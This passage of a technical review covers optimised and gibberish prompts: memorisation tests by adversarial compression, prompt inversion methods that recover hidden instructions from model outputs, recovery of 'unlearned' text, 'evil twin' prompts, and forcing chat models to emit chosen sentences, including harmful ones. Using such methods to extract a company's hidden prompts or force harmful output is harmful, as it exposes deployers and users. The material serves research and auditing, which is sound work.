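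Soft prompts are not bound by this budget because each vector contains thousands of numbers. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, calculated that a vector of 2,048 numbers, at 16 bits each, could in theory hold about 1,930 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. In their experiments, a single trained vector could make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce a text of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% accuracy. This worked as well for fan fiction published after October 2024 as for old books that may have been in the training data. Producing a passage with a soft prompt is therefore almost no evidence that the model had memorised it.

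### Memorised text from short prompts

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, based a test of memorisation on a similar idea. They look for the shortest prompt *x*\* that makes a model write a text *y* exactly when it always picks the most probable next token, and compute

$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{\text{tokens in } y}{\text{tokens in } x^*}.$$

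They count the text as memorised if the ratio is above 1. They start with five random tokens and run greedy coordinate search. If it succeeds, they try again with one token fewer, and if it fails, with five more. The search may miss shorter prompts, so the true ratio can be higher than the reported ratio.

In one example, a search added tokens after the request "Give me a famous quote." in a prompt to Llama-2-7B-chat. Two tokens, "Iron imper", were enough to produce a sixteen-word saying that begins "Imperfection is beauty, madness is genius". Two tokens carry about 30 bits. The saying is at least sixteen tokens long, which would need about 69 bits at a perplexity of 20, so the model probably supplied most of it, although "imper" supplies the start of the first word.

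By this test, Pythia-1.4B, an open model with public training data, had memorised almost half of a set of famous quotations and a smaller share of random Wikipedia sentences. Larger Pythia models had memorised more of the quotations. As controls, Schwarzschild and colleagues used random token strings and sentences from news articles published after the models were trained. They never found a prompt shorter than the target for either.

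The random strings were bound to pass, whatever the model had learned. Each prompt yields only one output when the model always picks the most probable token, and there are far fewer short prompts than long strings. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, at most about one random string in 32,000 can have a prompt shorter than itself. The news sentences are a real control because ordinary English is predictable, so it needs far fewer bits per token than the roughly 15 that a random string needs.

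*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterexample of this kind. The prompt had to give the whole target a probability of at least 0.9, a somewhat relaxed success condition. Llama 2 13B passed on the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", with a 14-token prompt for a 17-token target. It also passed on a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson, with a 22-token prompt for a 23-token target. Brunson made the remark during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained, so the model can't have memorised it. The prompt contained many of the remark's words.

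This can happen because a prompt can be shorter than its target and still have room for all the information in it. Twenty-two tokens can carry up to 330 bits, while 23 tokens of English at a perplexity of 20 need only about 100. A target-to-prompt length ratio just above 1 is therefore weak evidence of memorisation. A ratio of 8 or 10 is much harder to explain without memorisation.

Cooper and colleagues recommend running the same procedure on comparable texts that the model can't have seen, and claiming memorisation only when the procedure works clearly better on the suspected text. The comparison matters even with natural prompts. When they gave the model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages, it reproduced the next ten tokens of unseen passages about 24% as often as it did for passages from its training data.

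### Asking instead of searching

Shin and colleagues also hoped that AutoPrompt would be a practical alternative to fine-tuning, which means training a separate copy of the model for each task. A prompt takes almost no storage, and with only ten training examples for natural language inference, AutoPrompt did better on average than fine-tuning. But it needs labelled examples and access to the model's weights. An instruction-tuned model can follow a plain request without either, so there is now little reason to search for gibberish to get a task done.

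A plain question can also be enough to check where a model's answers come from. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) audits a benchmark in which models predict whether life-science programmes advanced. The audit withheld the evidence and asked for the recorded outcome, allowing "unknown" as a reply. The 238 definite answers were 83.6% accurate, and 93.7% of them matched the predictions made without the evidence. Models could therefore score well on the benchmark by recalling outcomes instead of reasoning about the evidence.

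However, asking a model questions tends to underestimate what it holds. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tests each fact with many phrasings, and reports that models hold more facts than even the best template reveals and that instruction tuning makes recall worse. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes encoding a fact from knowing it. A model encodes a fact if at least one context makes it reproduce the fact, but knows the fact only if it can answer however the question is phrased. A search for an optimised prompt tests only for encoding, and the test is valid only if the prompt does not contain the answer.

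That is still useful to an auditor checking whether a model retains text it no longer produces on request. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a small model on questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to forget some of them. After 16 steps of this "unlearning", the model could not complete any of the forgotten answers exactly, but short optimised prompts still recovered a considerable share. They found much the same with a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Because of the Brunson problem, a stricter audit would run the same search on a model that never saw the text. *Obliviate* (2025) presents another method for removing memorised text and checks its results using the compression ratio on the opening sentences of Harry Potter. It also warns that successful removal could make it harder to establish later what developers trained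 a model on.

A successful search also doesn't mean that ordinary users will see the text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compares how much training text models reproduce with ordinary prompts and with the opening of a training document. A score of 0.5 means as much as with the opening, and a lower score means less. For near-verbatim text, ordinary prompts scored between 0.017 and 0.201. But one model, OLMo 3, scored 0.744 with no prompt, so a test that supplies the openings of documents can miss text that a model produces unprompted.

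## Prompt inversion, and why unrestricted search returns gibberish

Prompt inversion means working back from a model's output to a prompt. Researchers use the term for two goals. Some want to recover the prompt that somebody actually used, such as the hidden instructions a company puts in front of its customers' messages. Others want any prompt that would produce the output, even if nobody ever typed it. Gibberish can meet the second goal but not the first, because people write their prompts in ordinary language.

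The two goals differ most clearly when the answer is short. NQ-Open, a collection of search-style questions with answers, lists "Sebastian Vettel" as the answer to "who is the youngest formula 1 world champion" and also to a question about the 2018 French Grand Prix. Other questions have the same answer, such as who won the Formula 1 title in 2011, so someone who sees only the name can at best guess the most likely question.

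Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, define inversion in the more permissive way. For a response *y*, they accept any prompt in the set

$$\mathcal{X}_y = \{x : d(P(\cdot \mid x),\, y) \le \varepsilon\},$$

where *d* measures how far the model's responses to *x* are from *y*, and ε is the tolerance. Recovery requires one particular member of this set, and *y* alone doesn't single it out. A long response usually narrows the set a lot because it repeats much of what the prompt asked for. A name hardly narrows it at all.

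### Unique hidden states, ambiguous text

A theorem seems to contradict this. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give a left-to-right model different hidden states at the last position. The model computes its next-token probabilities from this hidden state, which is a vector.

The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because some weights give the two prompts different vectors. Training starts from random weights, which have zero probability of falling in that set, and gradient descent doesn't move them into it. As a check, Nikolaou and colleagues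 compared about 5 billion pairs of real prompts on six models and found no two with the same vector. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no collisions at full precision, but it reports a modest number when the model's internal values were rounded to 4 bits.

SipIt, an algorithm based on the theorem, recovers a prompt from the hidden states at every position, all of which it needs. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one reproduces that state, then moves to the second position. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a 20-token prompt takes at most 640,000 trials. On GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, including some made of random tokens, while PEZ recovered none.

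Someone who sees only a response doesn't have these vectors. Suppose one prompt gives "Sebastian" a probability of 0.61 and another gives it 0.60. The hidden states differ, as the theorem requires, but both prompts will usually produce the same name. The theorem covers the step from prompt to vector, but not the conversion to text, which loses most of the vector's information.

*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows where that information is by replacing one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia passages and comparing the model's next-token probabilities before and after. When the synonym was far back in the text, the probabilities of the likely tokens could be almost the same as before, but the exact values across the full list still differed. Much of the remaining difference was among tokens so unlikely that they would almost never be sampled.

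The theorem implies that a gibberish string and a natural prompt almost never put the model in exactly the same internal state when it predicts the next token, so any equivalence between them is approximate.

### Inverters that learn from examples

One can train a second model to guess the prompt from an output, instead of running a new search for each output. Morris and colleagues started this line of work. They collected 2.33 million instructions, ran them through Llama-2 7B, and recorded the probabilities it gave to all 32,000 possible next tokens. Then they trained T5, a small model that turns one sequence into another, to reconstruct the instruction from those probabilities.

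The inverter recovered 27% of unseen instructions word for word, and 23% for the chat version of Llama-2. An inverter trained on the chat model's sampled text instead of its probabilities recovered none exactly, although it still got many of the words right. This fits the argument above about what sampling discards.

The inverter's mistakes are readable. It turned a question about the rules of a sit-and-go poker tournament into one about a standard Texas hold'em tournament. It also turned a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men* into one about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize, with the correct publication year for Salinger's book. The probabilities favoured neither title, so the inverter supplied plausible details.

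Trained inverters don't return gibberish because every prompt in their training data was written as an instruction by a person or a model, so they learn what prompts look like as well as how prompts relate to outputs. A readable reconstruction can therefore still be wrong. The inverter also does worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. For the chat model, exact recovery fell to about 8% on requests for code and 7% on a set of conversational prompts.

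Later inverters differ mainly in the model output they require. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities from several steps of the response instead of one, which in one case raised exact recovery from 17% to 60%. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) describes output2prompt, which uses only text but requires 64 outputs for each prompt. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) uses five outputs and no training, and has a language model propose and refine guesses.

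### Decoding the prompt backwards

Suhail and colleagues' method, PTP (previous-token prediction), needs only one response. PTP trains a language model to predict the previous token from the ones after it, instead of the next token from the ones before it. Given a response, this inverse model generates a prompt backwards, starting with the word just before the response. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, had already trained right-to-left models with up to 7 billion parameters, but they used them to check the answers of ordinary models.

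The training data comes from the target model itself, Qwen3-0.6B. Suhail and colleagues gave it each of its roughly 150,000 vocabulary tokens, let it continue for 256 tokens, and reversed each text. One pass through the vocabulary produces about 38 million tokens and takes about an hour on a single GPU. They trained the inverse model from scratch on these reversed texts, then fine-tuned it on 400 real prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, paired with Qwen's responses. Without the synthetic texts, the 400 prompts were far too few for the model to learn inversion.

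They tested it on 100 other ShareGPT prompts and fed the reconstructed prompts back to Qwen to see whether the responses matched. The table compares it with the best-trained version of output2prompt and with Reverse Prompt Engineering. BLEU measures overlap in short runs of words, ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, and cosine similarity compares embeddings of the whole texts.

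| Method | Prompt: "Exact" | Prompt: BLEU | Prompt: ROUGE-L | Prompt: cosine | Response: ROUGE-L | Response: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTP | 64.8 | 63.1 | 67.0 | 86.1 | 71.4 | 88.1 |
| output2prompt | 25.4 | 40.6 | 69.9 | 89.4 | 64.2 | 86.2 |
| Reverse Prompt Engineering | 0.6 | 2.4 | 11.9 | 65.3 | 34.4 | 88.8 |

Suhail and colleagues define the "Exact" column as the share of prompts recovered token for token, but this can't be correct, because they also report a token F1 score of 63.6 for PTP. A perfectly recovered prompt has a token F1 of 100, so if 64.8% of the prompts were perfect, the average F1 would be at least 64.8. The column probably measures the share of tokens in the right position, so it isn't comparable with Morris and colleagues' 27%. PTP's higher BLEU score is better evidence that it reproduces the original wording more often, though output2prompt is slightly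 ahead on ROUGE-L and cosine similarity.

The bottom row shows that a method can do much better at one goal of inversion than the other. Reverse Prompt Engineering almost completely failed to recover the prompts, yet its prompts produced responses about as close to the originals as PTP's by cosine similarity. But cosine similarity is a lenient measure, and by ROUGE-L the method's responses were much further from the originals.

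Sampling from the inverse model several times gives several candidate prompts for the same response. For a response to "How to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies?", one of seven candidates was the exact prompt. Another was a request for a list of businesses' pricing strategies, and a third was about attracting clients. Suhail and colleagues say such alternatives would produce similar responses, but this is not always true. In another case, the original prompt was a question about whether it is appropriate to coordinate prices with competitors, and the reconstruction was about a product "double-crossing a new venture with a supplier". Given the reconstruction, Qwen gave advice on suppliers and double-crossing ventures. Suhail and colleagues describe this advice as semantically consistent with the original response, but it would not have helped someone who wanted to know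 about price coordination.

### What the search leaves out

Gradient-guided searches have no training prompts to imitate. Nando Tezoh and colleagues argue that this is where the gibberish comes from. For an answer *a*, the usual search looks for the question *q* that solves

$$\min_q \; -\log P(a \mid q).$$

This finds the question that makes the answer most probable, but inversion asks how probable the question is, given the answer. By Bayes' rule,

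$$P(q \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid q)\,P(q)}{P(a)}.$$

*P*(*a*) is the same for every question, so the most probable question solves

$$\min_q \; -\log P(a \mid q) - \log P(q).$$

The extra term, *P*(*q*), is the prior, the probability of the question before seeing the answer. A language model can estimate it as the question's fluency. Leaving it out means assuming that every string of tokens is equally likely to be the question.

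A made-up example with ten-token prompts and natural logarithms shows what difference this makes.

| Prompt | *P*(*a* \| *q*) | −log *P*(*a* \| *q*) | −log *P*(*q*) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific question, perplexity 30 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 34.0 | 34.7 |
| Gibberish, perplexity 32,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 103.7 | 103.7 |
| Bland question, perplexity 10 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 23.0 | 27.6 |

Without the prior, the gibberish ranks first by a small margin. With the prior, it falls far behind, and the bland question ranks first even though it produces the answer only once in a hundred tries. This ranking is correct under Bayes' rule because the bland question is 3<sup>10</sup>, or about 59,000, times as common as the specific one, so it would account for more of the occasions on which the answer appears. But someone who wants a prompt that reliably produces the answer would not choose the bland question.

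### Counting the strings

A search without a prior ends up outside ordinary language because ordinary text makes up a tiny fraction of the available strings. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>45</sup> ten-token strings. Suppose that ordinary text offers about 30 plausible choices for each token (a perplexity of 30). Then only 30<sup>10</sup>, or about 6 × 10<sup>14</sup>, of those strings are ordinary text, roughly one in 2 × 10<sup>30</sup>. If just one gibberish string in 10<sup>20</sup> scored better than every ordinary one, there would be about 10<sup>25</sup> such strings. The vocabulary of Llama 3 models, with about 128,000 tokens, raises the total number of ten-token strings to about 10<sup>51</sup>.

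The best-scoring string is therefore likely to be gibberish, provided that scores vary enough among gibberish strings for a few to be very good. Counting strings can't show whether scores vary that much. It also ignores an advantage of readable prompts, which is that one can tell the model to repeat the answer. So a gibberish prompt that scores better than the true question may not score better than every readable prompt.

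A search can also return gibberish because readable prompts are a tiny fraction of all token strings. If it starts from arbitrary tokens and changes one at a time, it has almost no chance of reaching a readable prompt, even if the best prompt is readable. This is probably why the cold-started search for the saying about the waves missed a much better plain question. Gibberish could therefore come from either the objective or the search path, and it takes an experiment to tell which.

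### Testing the prior on 371 questions

Nando Tezoh and colleagues ran such an experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, a small model they had first fine-tuned on NQ-Open. They took 371 question-answer pairs from the dataset's test split and looked for questions that would lead to each answer. Three of their methods searched for ten-token prompts: greedy coordinate search, the same search with the fluency term added, and PEZ, which rounds vectors to tokens.

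Their own method samples questions instead of optimising them, using the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. At each step it proposes a small edit to the current question *q*, usually replacing a token or two, and otherwise inserting or deleting one. A language model suggests the new tokens from the surrounding words. The algorithm accepts the edited question *q′* with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{P(a \mid q')\,P(q')\;Q(q \mid q')}{P(a \mid q)\,P(q)\;Q(q' \mid q)}\right),$$

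where *Q*(*q′* | *q*) is the probability of proposing that edit. The *Q* terms correct for edits that are easier to propose in one direction than the other. When they cancel out, an edit that improves the combined score always goes through, and one that halves *P*(*a* | *q*)*P*(*q*) goes through half the time. Since the algorithm sometimes accepts a worse question, it can escape a local optimum. Run for long enough, it visits each question in proportion to *P*(*q* | *a*).

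The sampler starts from a question written by a reverse model, a second copy of Llama that Nando Tezoh and colleagues trained on reversed question-answer pairs. It reads an answer backwards and writes a question for it, much as PTP does. They ran the other three methods both from random tokens and from the reverse model's questions. The table compares the results with the true questions, and confidence in it means *P*(*a* | *q*).

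| Method | Start | Confidence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | random | much higher | far lower |
| Greedy search | reverse model | much higher | better, still far lower |
| Greedy search with fluency term | random | about the same | far lower |
| Greedy search with fluency term | reverse model | lower | somewhat lower |
| PEZ | random | about the same | far lower |
| PEZ | reverse model | about the same | better, still far lower |
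| Sampling | reverse model | slightly lower | closest to the true questions |

Nando Tezoh and colleagues say that all three methods produce pseudoprompts when they start from random tokens. Strictly, though, a pseudoprompt must predict the answer at least as well as the true question does, and only greedy search without the fluency term clearly meets that condition.

The results support both explanations of gibberish. Starting from a readable question, greedy search without the fluency term still drifted into unreadable text, such as "Ich GraphQL'deki scoreboard racing driverFileNotFoundExceptioneastwstring" for "Sebastian Vettel". The starting point can't explain that, so the objective must be at least partly responsible. But greedy search with the fluency term, which includes the prior in the objective, also returned gibberish, such as "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel" for Roger Federer,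 when it started from random tokens. Leaving out the prior is therefore not the whole cause of pseudoprompts, as the paper's summary of its contributions suggests.

### How far the explanation goes

The sampler's advantage is smaller than the headline comparison makes it look. A language model judge chose the sampled question as the most plausible for 329 of the 371 answers, compared with 23 for PEZ and 19 for the two greedy searches combined. However, the competing prompts all came from random starts, and the judge was instructed to consider naturalness and non-English characters. The comparison also left out the closest competitor, greedy search with both the fluency term and a warm start. The paper reports the sampler only with a warm start, so it is unclear how much of its fluency comes from the reverse model.

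Fluent questions can also be the wrong questions. In thirteen examples that Nando Tezoh and colleagues give from the comparison with random starts, the sampled question leads to the target answer only twice. When the target was the year LeBron James started in the NBA, the sampled question was about a television show's release on DVD. This is the bland-question problem from the made-up example, and these results suggest that it is common. Greedy search without the fluency term also reached the target in only two of the thirteen. A small model may give the correct answer a low probability even when given the true question, so matching that probability is not a demanding standard.

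All of this comes from one preprint and a model with about a billion parameters, but *BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026), published a month earlier, provides independent support for the role of the prior. It also samples prompts in proportion to the product of likelihood and prior, using gradients to propose edits, but its likelihood covers several examples of a task instead of one answer. A warm start is not always necessary, since the best of ten *BayesPO* runs that started from random tokens, given four examples of English sentences rendered in classical Chinese, found a Chinese prompt meaning "Write it as a simple ancient Chinese expression."

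Zhou and Ou also ran into local optima. When they searched for a prompt that would complete a line of poetry, a single sampler got stuck near a wrong line. They solved this by running several samplers at once, some of which accepted bad edits more readily, and swapping prompts between them. They also optimized existing readable prompts for 24 small tasks, raising average accuracy from 60.0% to 63.2%. But on some tasks accuracy fell while the combined score improved, probably because a handful of examples wasn't enough to define the task.

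Adding fluency to the objective is an older idea. In 2022, *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* combined it with random noise to find prompts that help GPT-2 Large judge film reviews. A gibberish prompt reached 87.6% accuracy with a perplexity above a million, while the fragment *Kubrick, "The Shining* reached 87.5% with a perplexity of 13. Some prompts were therefore both accurate and readable, but the search without the fluency term did not favor them. Typical prompts were much less readable than this fragment. With ten-token prompts, the fluency term cut the average log-perplexity from 13.75 to 9.86, which is still a perplexity of about 19,000. Whether the fluency term hurts performance seems to depend on the target. It slightly raised accuracy on film reviews, but Melamed and colleagues found that a similar penalty made their prompts worse at matching a model's full range of responses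 to a request.

The prior, *P*(*q*), describes how common a text is. Leaving it out explains why searches find gibberish, but not why the gibberish works. The gibberish works because of the other term, *P*(*a* | *q*), which the Bayesian argument takes as given. A model could have produced confused output for every unreadable string, in which case leaving out the prior would have done little harm. Some of these prompts may work as badly scrambled keywords. The ones for racing drivers include "racing driver", "turbo" and "Ferrari", and the ones for the First World War include "allied" and "Germany".

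## Gibberish prompts equivalent to natural ones

A gibberish prompt that makes a model answer "Sebastian Vettel" only has to elicit one short answer. Matching an open-ended request is harder, because a chat model asked to describe star formation can write a vast number of different answers, some much more probable than others. A gibberish prompt equivalent to that request should make each of those answers about as probable as the request does. Melamed and colleagues call a gibberish prompt that comes close to this an "evil twin" of the request.

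### Measuring the distance between two prompts

Write *p*\* for the original prompt, *p* for its possible twin, and *P*(*d* | *p*) for the probability that the model responds to *p* with the whole text *d*. The distance from *p*\* to *p* is

$$D(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\big].$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions over answers. It is the average log-probability that the model's answers to the original prompt lose when *p* replaces *p*\*. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and the smaller it is, the closer the two prompts are to functional equivalence.

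Nobody can average over every possible answer, so Melamed and colleagues sample *n* answers to the original prompt and use those:

$$\hat{D} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(d_i \mid p^*) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(d_i \mid p).$$

The first sum doesn't contain *p*. It stays the same whatever string the search tries, so the search can ignore it. Minimising the distance then means maximising the second sum, and since a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product,

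$$\arg\min_p \hat{D} = \arg\max_p \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(d_i \mid p) = \arg\max_p \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(d_i \mid p).$$

The product is the probability that *n* separate answers to *p* would be exactly the sampled texts. The closest prompt on the sample is therefore the one that makes those texts most likely, called the maximum-likelihood estimate. Finding it means minimising the usual loss summed over the *n* texts, which greedy coordinate search can do without modification. The search requires only the answers to the original prompt, not the prompt itself.

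Suppose a request has just three possible answers, A, B and C.

| Prompt | A | B | C | Average loss | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.030 | 0 |
| First candidate | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.055 | 0.025 |
| Second candidate | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.313 | 1.283 |

Each distance is the average loss minus 1.030, the constant that the search omits. The second candidate is much farther from the original than the first because it gives B and C almost no probability, even though it almost always produces the original's most probable answer.

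Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025), in *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, use the term "evil twin" in a much weaker sense, for strings that match only one text. On SmolLM-360M, a small open model, nonsense containing the word "California" gave the continuation "the University of California" a loss of 6.44, compared with 7.27 for the original opening, about a founding director who left. Even the lower loss means a probability of at most 0.16%. They also report that the two prompts in such a pair leave the model with notably different patterns of uncertainty.

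### The reconstruction experiment

Melamed and colleagues drew 100 requests at random from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for training chat models, and sampled 100 answers to each from Vicuna-7B. They showed the answers to GPT-4 and asked for five short prompts that could have produced them. They picked one of the five at random as the readable baseline to compare with the gibberish prompts and as the starting point for the warm-started searches.

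| Search | Closer to the request than GPT-4's guess |
|---|---|
| Cold start | 54% |
| Warm start | 92% |
| Warm start with fluency penalty | 81% |
| Warm start with English-only vocabulary | 94% |

The cold start's 54% is no better than a coin toss could produce.

The fluency penalty was an attempt to make the strings readable. It changes the quantity to minimise to

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(d_i \mid p) - \gamma \log P(p),$$

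where γ sets the weight on the prompt's own probability. (The paper prints a plus sign before γ, which would reward improbable prompts and is presumably a slip.) Melamed and colleagues tried four values of γ between 0.01 and 1 and found a trade-off between readability and closeness to the request. They settled on 0.05. Bayes' rule, which supplies the prior missing from the plain search, would put γ at 1/*n*, or 0.01 for 100 texts, so their penalty was five times as heavy as the prior alone would justify. The penalised search lost to the ordinary warm start on 70% of the requests. It didn't make the strings readable either, though they contained fewer odd characters.

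For the English-only version, they kept only the tokens that appear in a body of English text, which removed about 15,000 of the 32,000. The distances did not change significantly, so evil twins do not need Cyrillic letters or stray symbols to work. For the question "When were atomic weapons first used?", the search returned ". enk Years first use ob atomic weaponsandal aws", with a distance of 2.4.

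Gibberish prompts can also consist of whole words. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) trained a small model on children's stories, using a vocabulary of complete words instead of fragments. For the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", their search found a string that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat Jazz Tom".

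### What a distance of 4.4 means

The distance adds up many small differences over a whole text. The star string's distance of 4.4 means that a typical answer to the request about star formation is e<sup>4.4</sup>, or about 80, times less probable under the gibberish than under the request. For GPT-4's guess, at 16.3, the factor is about 12 million. If the answers are 100 tokens long, each token is on average only about 4% less probable under the gibberish and 15% less probable under the guess.

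The two prompts are still easy to tell apart. Someone who knew both prompts and saw one answer to the real request would typically find it 80 times as probable under the request as under the gibberish prompt. Two or three answers would be enough to identify which prompt produced them. The theorem about hidden states already rules out exact equivalence for almost any pair of prompts, but a distance of 4.4 is much larger than a rounding difference.

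Melamed and colleagues give Pinsker's inequality as one reason for choosing this measure. It limits how much the probability of any kind of answer (for example, answers that mention gravity) can differ between the two prompts:

$$\max_{S}\, \big|P(S \mid p^*) - P(S \mid p)\big| \le \sqrt{D/2}.$$

With *D* = 4.4, the right-hand side is about 1.5. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the inequality guarantees nothing here. It is informative only when *D* is below 2. The prompt requesting a data model of a car-sharing driver has a gibberish counterpart at a distance of 1.6, which gives a limit of 0.89, still a very loose bound.

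As a more practical check, Melamed and colleagues had GPT-4 grade how well Vicuna's responses to 100 warm-started strings answered the original requests. It rated 71 as faithful answers, 22 as partial ones and 7 as complete failures. For some requests, the search found no close equivalent, and there may not be one. For the bare statement "I started eating healthier.", the best of the four searches ended at 17.7, further away than GPT-4's guess about stars.

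### How fair the comparison is

GPT-4 inferred its prompts from the answers without seeing the original requests, and some of its guesses are poor. From the answers to "Design a product to help people manage their time", it inferred a request to describe a time management app that uses machine learning. That guess had a distance of 32.9. For "Name two ways to aerate soil.", it guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a distance of 19.4, compared with 3.7 for a gibberish string containing "aerate soil kar két waysierno". The guess left out the number, which the gibberish included as "két", Hungarian for "two".

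The measure also counts differences that no reader would care about. Most people would consider "What is the difference between active and regular listening?" a fair rewording of "Compare and contrast active listening and regular listening", yet its distance is 5.3, larger than the star string's. If the response's first word is 90% likely to be a certain word under the original request but only 0.1% likely under the rewording, that adds almost 6 to the distance, even if everything after the first word has the same probabilities under both.

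A bigger problem is that the comparison favored the search. The search tried many candidates and chose among them by their loss on the sampled answers, which tracks the distance used to decide the winner. GPT-4 made five suggestions without feedback, and one was chosen at random. For the atomic weapons question, three of its suggestions had distances of 28.3, 12.3 and 6.3, so keeping the best of the five would probably have cut the gibberish's lead. The experiment lacks the obvious control, which is to score many readable prompts in the same way, including terse ones like "star formation process, describe", and compare the best of them with the gibberish.

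The warm start also means that many of the winning strings are garbled versions of GPT-4's guesses. One guess, which scored 8.6, asked for a reply to a customer who had been sent the wrong item. The search turned it into a string that scored 0.9 and still contains "Write a customer service response" and "received the wrong item". Similarly, "cation of stars" in the star string looks like a remnant of "creation of new stars" in GPT-4's guess. The 92% therefore partly measures how much editing can improve a readable prompt.

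But leftovers can't be the whole explanation, because cold-started searches also find readable fragments. For a request to define artificial intelligence in one sentence, the cold start produced a string containing "artific" and "defin", with a distance of 3.7, against 10.9 for GPT-4's guess. The 54% is the more informative result because the search started from nothing readable and still did about as well as a capable model's guess. That is surprising, but it doesn't show that gibberish works better than language, since the original request has a distance of zero and is closer than any of the strings.

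Duan and colleagues count a string as equivalent to a sentence if a model can translate the string back into that sentence. Their search starts from the sentence's own words, shuffled and mixed with exclamation marks. It then looks for the string that maximises the probability, summed over Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, of the model producing the original sentence when told to reconstruct it. The two models answered 90% of questions about invented entities correctly on average when given these strings, compared with 93% when given the original questions. On school arithmetic, they answered 31% correctly with the strings and 74% with the originals. A string can therefore keep enough of a sentence for one task but not another, probably because one wrong number or relation is enough to make an arithmetic answer wrong.

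### Forcing one chosen text

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) tested how often gibberish can make a chat model write a particular sentence. They collected 200 opening sentences from Wikipedia, 200 news headlines and 200 opening sentences from corporate emails. For each target, they ran greedy coordinate search on a 20-token prompt that started as a row of exclamation marks. A prompt succeeded if the output contained the exact target when the model always picked the most probable next token.

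| Model | Wikipedia | Headlines | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

A fourth set, of harmful sentences, proved no harder to force than the harmless ones.

It is important to check what the model actually writes, because Cooper and colleagues found that prompts the compression test's published code marks as successful often fail to reproduce the target. That code checks each token with the correct preceding text already in place.

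The search succeeded much less often on longer targets. On the two 7B models, it succeeded for 91% (Vicuna) and 71% (LLaMA) of targets with up to ten tokens, but for fewer than 20% and 10% of those with more than 22. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that a prompt mainly influences the first few tokens of the output, after which the model relies more on the text it has already generated. Another possible explanation is the information budget, since a longer target takes more bits to specify. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised LLaMA2-7B's success rate on Wikipedia sentences from 40% to 67%, which is consistent with this explanation. But 20 tokens should in principle have been plenty for most of these sentences, so the search probably uses only a fraction of the prompt's capacity.

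Cherepanova and Zou also expected improbable targets to be harder to elicit. Datasets with higher average perplexity did have lower success rates, but there were only four datasets, and individual sentences showed no clear trend. Two other results are more convincing evidence. The search succeeded for under 3% of random token strings. For 60 facts from the Harry Potter books, it succeeded for 66% on LLaMA2-7B but only 36% on a version trained to forget the books, which had made the same targets less probable.

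Next, they compared the gibberish with a plain instruction, "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the target. For LLaMA2-7B on Wikipedia sentences, the average loss per token was 0.60 with gibberish and 1.9 with the instruction, or typical token probabilities of 55% and 15%. (The paper calls these losses perplexities, but a perplexity can't be below 1, so they must be logarithms.) For Vicuna-7B, the instruction worked better than gibberish, with typical token probabilities of 91% and 77%. Cherepanova and Zou attribute the difference between the models to Vicuna's extensive training on user-shared conversations.

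LLaMA's result is weak evidence that gibberish is better than a plain request. The comparison seems to include only gibberish prompts that had succeeded, and it compares an optimised string with a single fixed wording. A chat model may also open with a phrase such as "Sure, here is the sentence" before repeating the target sentence. The target would then get a high loss even though the model had followed the request.

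Cherepanova and Zou plotted the hidden state at the last token of each prompt in LLaMA2-7B using UMAP, which draws long vectors as points on a flat map. Successful gibberish, natural prompts and random tokens formed separate clusters. So the model processes successful gibberish differently from both random tokens and natural prompts. The difference from natural prompts is less certain, because those prompts apparently all shared the "Repeat this sentence" wording and might have clustered together for that reason alone.

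### Results on newer models

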